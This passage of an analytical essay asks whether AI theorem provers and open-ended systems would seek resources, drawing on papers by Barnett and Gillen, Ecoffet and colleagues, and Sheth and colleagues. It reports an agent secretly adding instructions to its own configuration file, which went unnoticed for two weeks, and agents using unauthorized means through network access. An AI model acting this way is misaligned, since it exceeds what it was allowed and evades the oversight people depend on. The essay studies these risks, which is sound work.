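If a prover could be both powerful and safe, people might use it to make other AI safe. In a later online discussion, someone asked Yudkowsky and Soares whether a proof about well-behaved optimizers could help with this. They replied that the main obstacle was stating the theorem. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that has to put two strawberries, identical at the cellular level, on a plate without destroying the world. He thinks that anyone who could formally state that the AI would do this would already have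 done more work than is needed to make it safe.

Soares explained that it is easy to define a procedure that picks the best action, given a correct description of what each action leads to and how good each outcome is. Proving that such a procedure exists achieves little, because most of the difficulty lies in producing the description. He knew of no one close to finding a useful theorem, though he didn't claim that none exists.

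A system that chooses its own theorems still faces this difficulty. It can generate any number of well-formed statements, but the checker can't identify which ones describe something people need. The system can choose conjectures by pass rate, proof length or links to other theorems without knowing anything about the world. To choose theorems because they would make a bridge safer or an AI more reliable, it would need to know about bridges, AI systems and people. The more its choices depend on usefulness to people, the more it needs to model the world, and having a world model is one of the four conditions for seeking resources.

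### Whether hard research has to pursue outcomes

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, give a more general reason to expect agency from AI that does difficult research. They define hard tasks by four features:

- Very few of the possible series of actions succeed.
- People can describe the desired outcome but not the steps that lead to it.
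- The AI has to do things it wasn't trained to do.
- The task requires a wide range of skills.

Barnett and Gillen's examples include the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody can prepare an AI for every obstacle in such a project, so it has to work out new strategies itself. A strategy for an unforeseen obstacle is good if it still leads to the desired outcome, so they argue that the AI's behaviour will look like the pursuit of outcomes. They call this approximate consequentialism.

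They define it with mutual information (MI), which measures how much one thing reveals about another. Let a be the AI's early actions, s the later state of the world and g whether the AI achieved its goal. The goal is consequentialist if

MI(a; g | s) ≤ ε

for some small ε. In other words, once the later state is known, the actions that led to it reveal almost nothing more about whether the AI succeeded. Suppose two runs both end with an accepted proof on file, but one of them used other people's computers without permission. If the goal is only to have a proof, both runs succeed equally. A rule against unauthorized computers would distinguish them because it concerns how the AI acted.

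Barnett and Gillen allow for such rules and don't claim that a capable AI would use any means necessary. They expect simple rules to fail under pressure. For example, someone forbidden to lie can still mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. They also argue that current training methods specify goals too imprecisely to ensure that an AI learns the right goals and rules.

Chess is one of their examples of a goal that combines an outcome with rules, since the player seeks checkmate through legal moves. Formal proof works the same way. A prover can be thoroughly consequentialist about proofs, trying anything that leads to an accepted one, but its only possible actions are proof steps. Its obstacles may be new and difficult, but they are all mathematical. The argument therefore doesn't show that such a prover would have goals about computers or people.

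The argument applies better to an AI that does a mathematician's whole job. Barnett and Gillen mention that a mathematical AI would have to explain very complicated results to people and might need new concepts to do so. It might also have to choose which projects to pursue, run experiments and divide the work among other systems. Each of these tasks adds obstacles outside the formal system and actions that have effects there, and obtaining more computing power could become just another part of the job.

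### What research on open-ended systems adds

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why it can be hard to predict what an open-ended system will pursue. They distinguish between the ideal objective the designers hope to achieve, the explicit incentives that drive the search, and the agent incentives that the resulting agents pursue. Explicit incentives usually translate the ideal objective directly in ordinary machine learning, but in an open-ended search they are a guess about what will eventually produce something good.

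Ecoffet and colleagues use evolution as their main example. Even if evolution's ideal objective had been to produce beneficial intelligence, its explicit incentives would still have been survival and reproduction. Human desires differ from both, as birth control shows. The researchers regard some of this divergence as good, because much of what people value, such as art and justice, goes beyond reproduction. AI safety research usually tries to keep an agent's incentives close to those its designers chose, so the researchers see a tension between controlling an open-ended system and benefiting from its creativity.

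In self-play, the ideal objective might be to find important new theorems, while the explicit incentive might be a reward for posing problems the prover sometimes solves. The agent incentives are whatever the conjecturer has learned to pursue. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring how predictable such a system is by running it for a while, making several copies and continuing each with different random choices. For a conjecturer, this would show whether copies with a shared history go on to favour the same kinds of problem. Ecoffet and colleagues offer few firm recommendations because the field had little evidence.

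Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, adopt the definition by Hughes and colleagues and argue that a single safety test can't be enough for an open-ended system, because a system whose output seems safe today may later produce a more novel one that isn't. They also argue that the objectives of such a system can change as it runs. They cite a report that an agent called OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and that people noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later.

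Self-play provers fit this description only partly. SGS keeps generating problems, but people set its reward formula and its guide stays fixed. Each new conjecture gives the prover a goal that ends with a proof or a failed round, and doesn't change the system's overall purpose. A system that could rewrite its own standards would be closer to what Sheth and colleagues describe. Lenat's EURISKO, which modified its own rules for judging concepts, was an early step in that direction.

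Sheth and colleagues treat resource use mainly as a burden, not as something a system might seek. They note that FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a new method for packing items into bins, and that it is hard to predict when such a search will succeed. Their proposed remedies would also limit resource-seeking, including computing limits that adapt to the system, sealed environments, restrictions on actions with serious consequences, and limits on how much each output may differ from the last.

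None of these papers shows that generating new problems leads a system to seek resources. They argue instead that people may find it harder to notice if a system's goals have changed. Hughes and colleagues describe solutions to such safety problems as minimum specifications for any open-ended system worth building, and suggest developing them alongside the system because they may depend on its design.

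### Two cases from 2026

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Lean's community certified in November 2026 didn't take a planet of supercomputers, which removed one premise of Minsky's story. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reported that Levent Alpöge found the proof with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

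People had already chosen this goal, a hypothesis dating from 1859, and the task was complete once Lean accepted a proof. The case is therefore weak evidence about systems that choose their own theorems or have no end point. A proof also can't show whether the system that found it could have taken more computing power, or would have if people had given it too little.

The result supports Ngo's guess that an AI could prove the hypothesis without first taking over the world's resources. But Claude is a general language model that has learned about computers, companies and people as well as mathematics, not the purely mathematical system Ngo imagined or the shallow one Yudkowsky thought might be enough. So ignorance of the outside world does not explain why its work on this theorem stayed within bounds. The safety of general models has to depend more on what they can access, how long they work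 unsupervised and what other goals they have learned.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that agents with network access had used unauthorized means while working on bounded tasks. These agents had no open-ended objective, so bounding a task is not enough to keep an agent to the intended means. Network access made the unauthorized means available, and the agents had enough time to use them. The tasks were not mathematical, but an agent with internet access that has to prove one theorem would be in much the same position. A goal of proving as many theorems as possible would add a reason to continue after the first proof.
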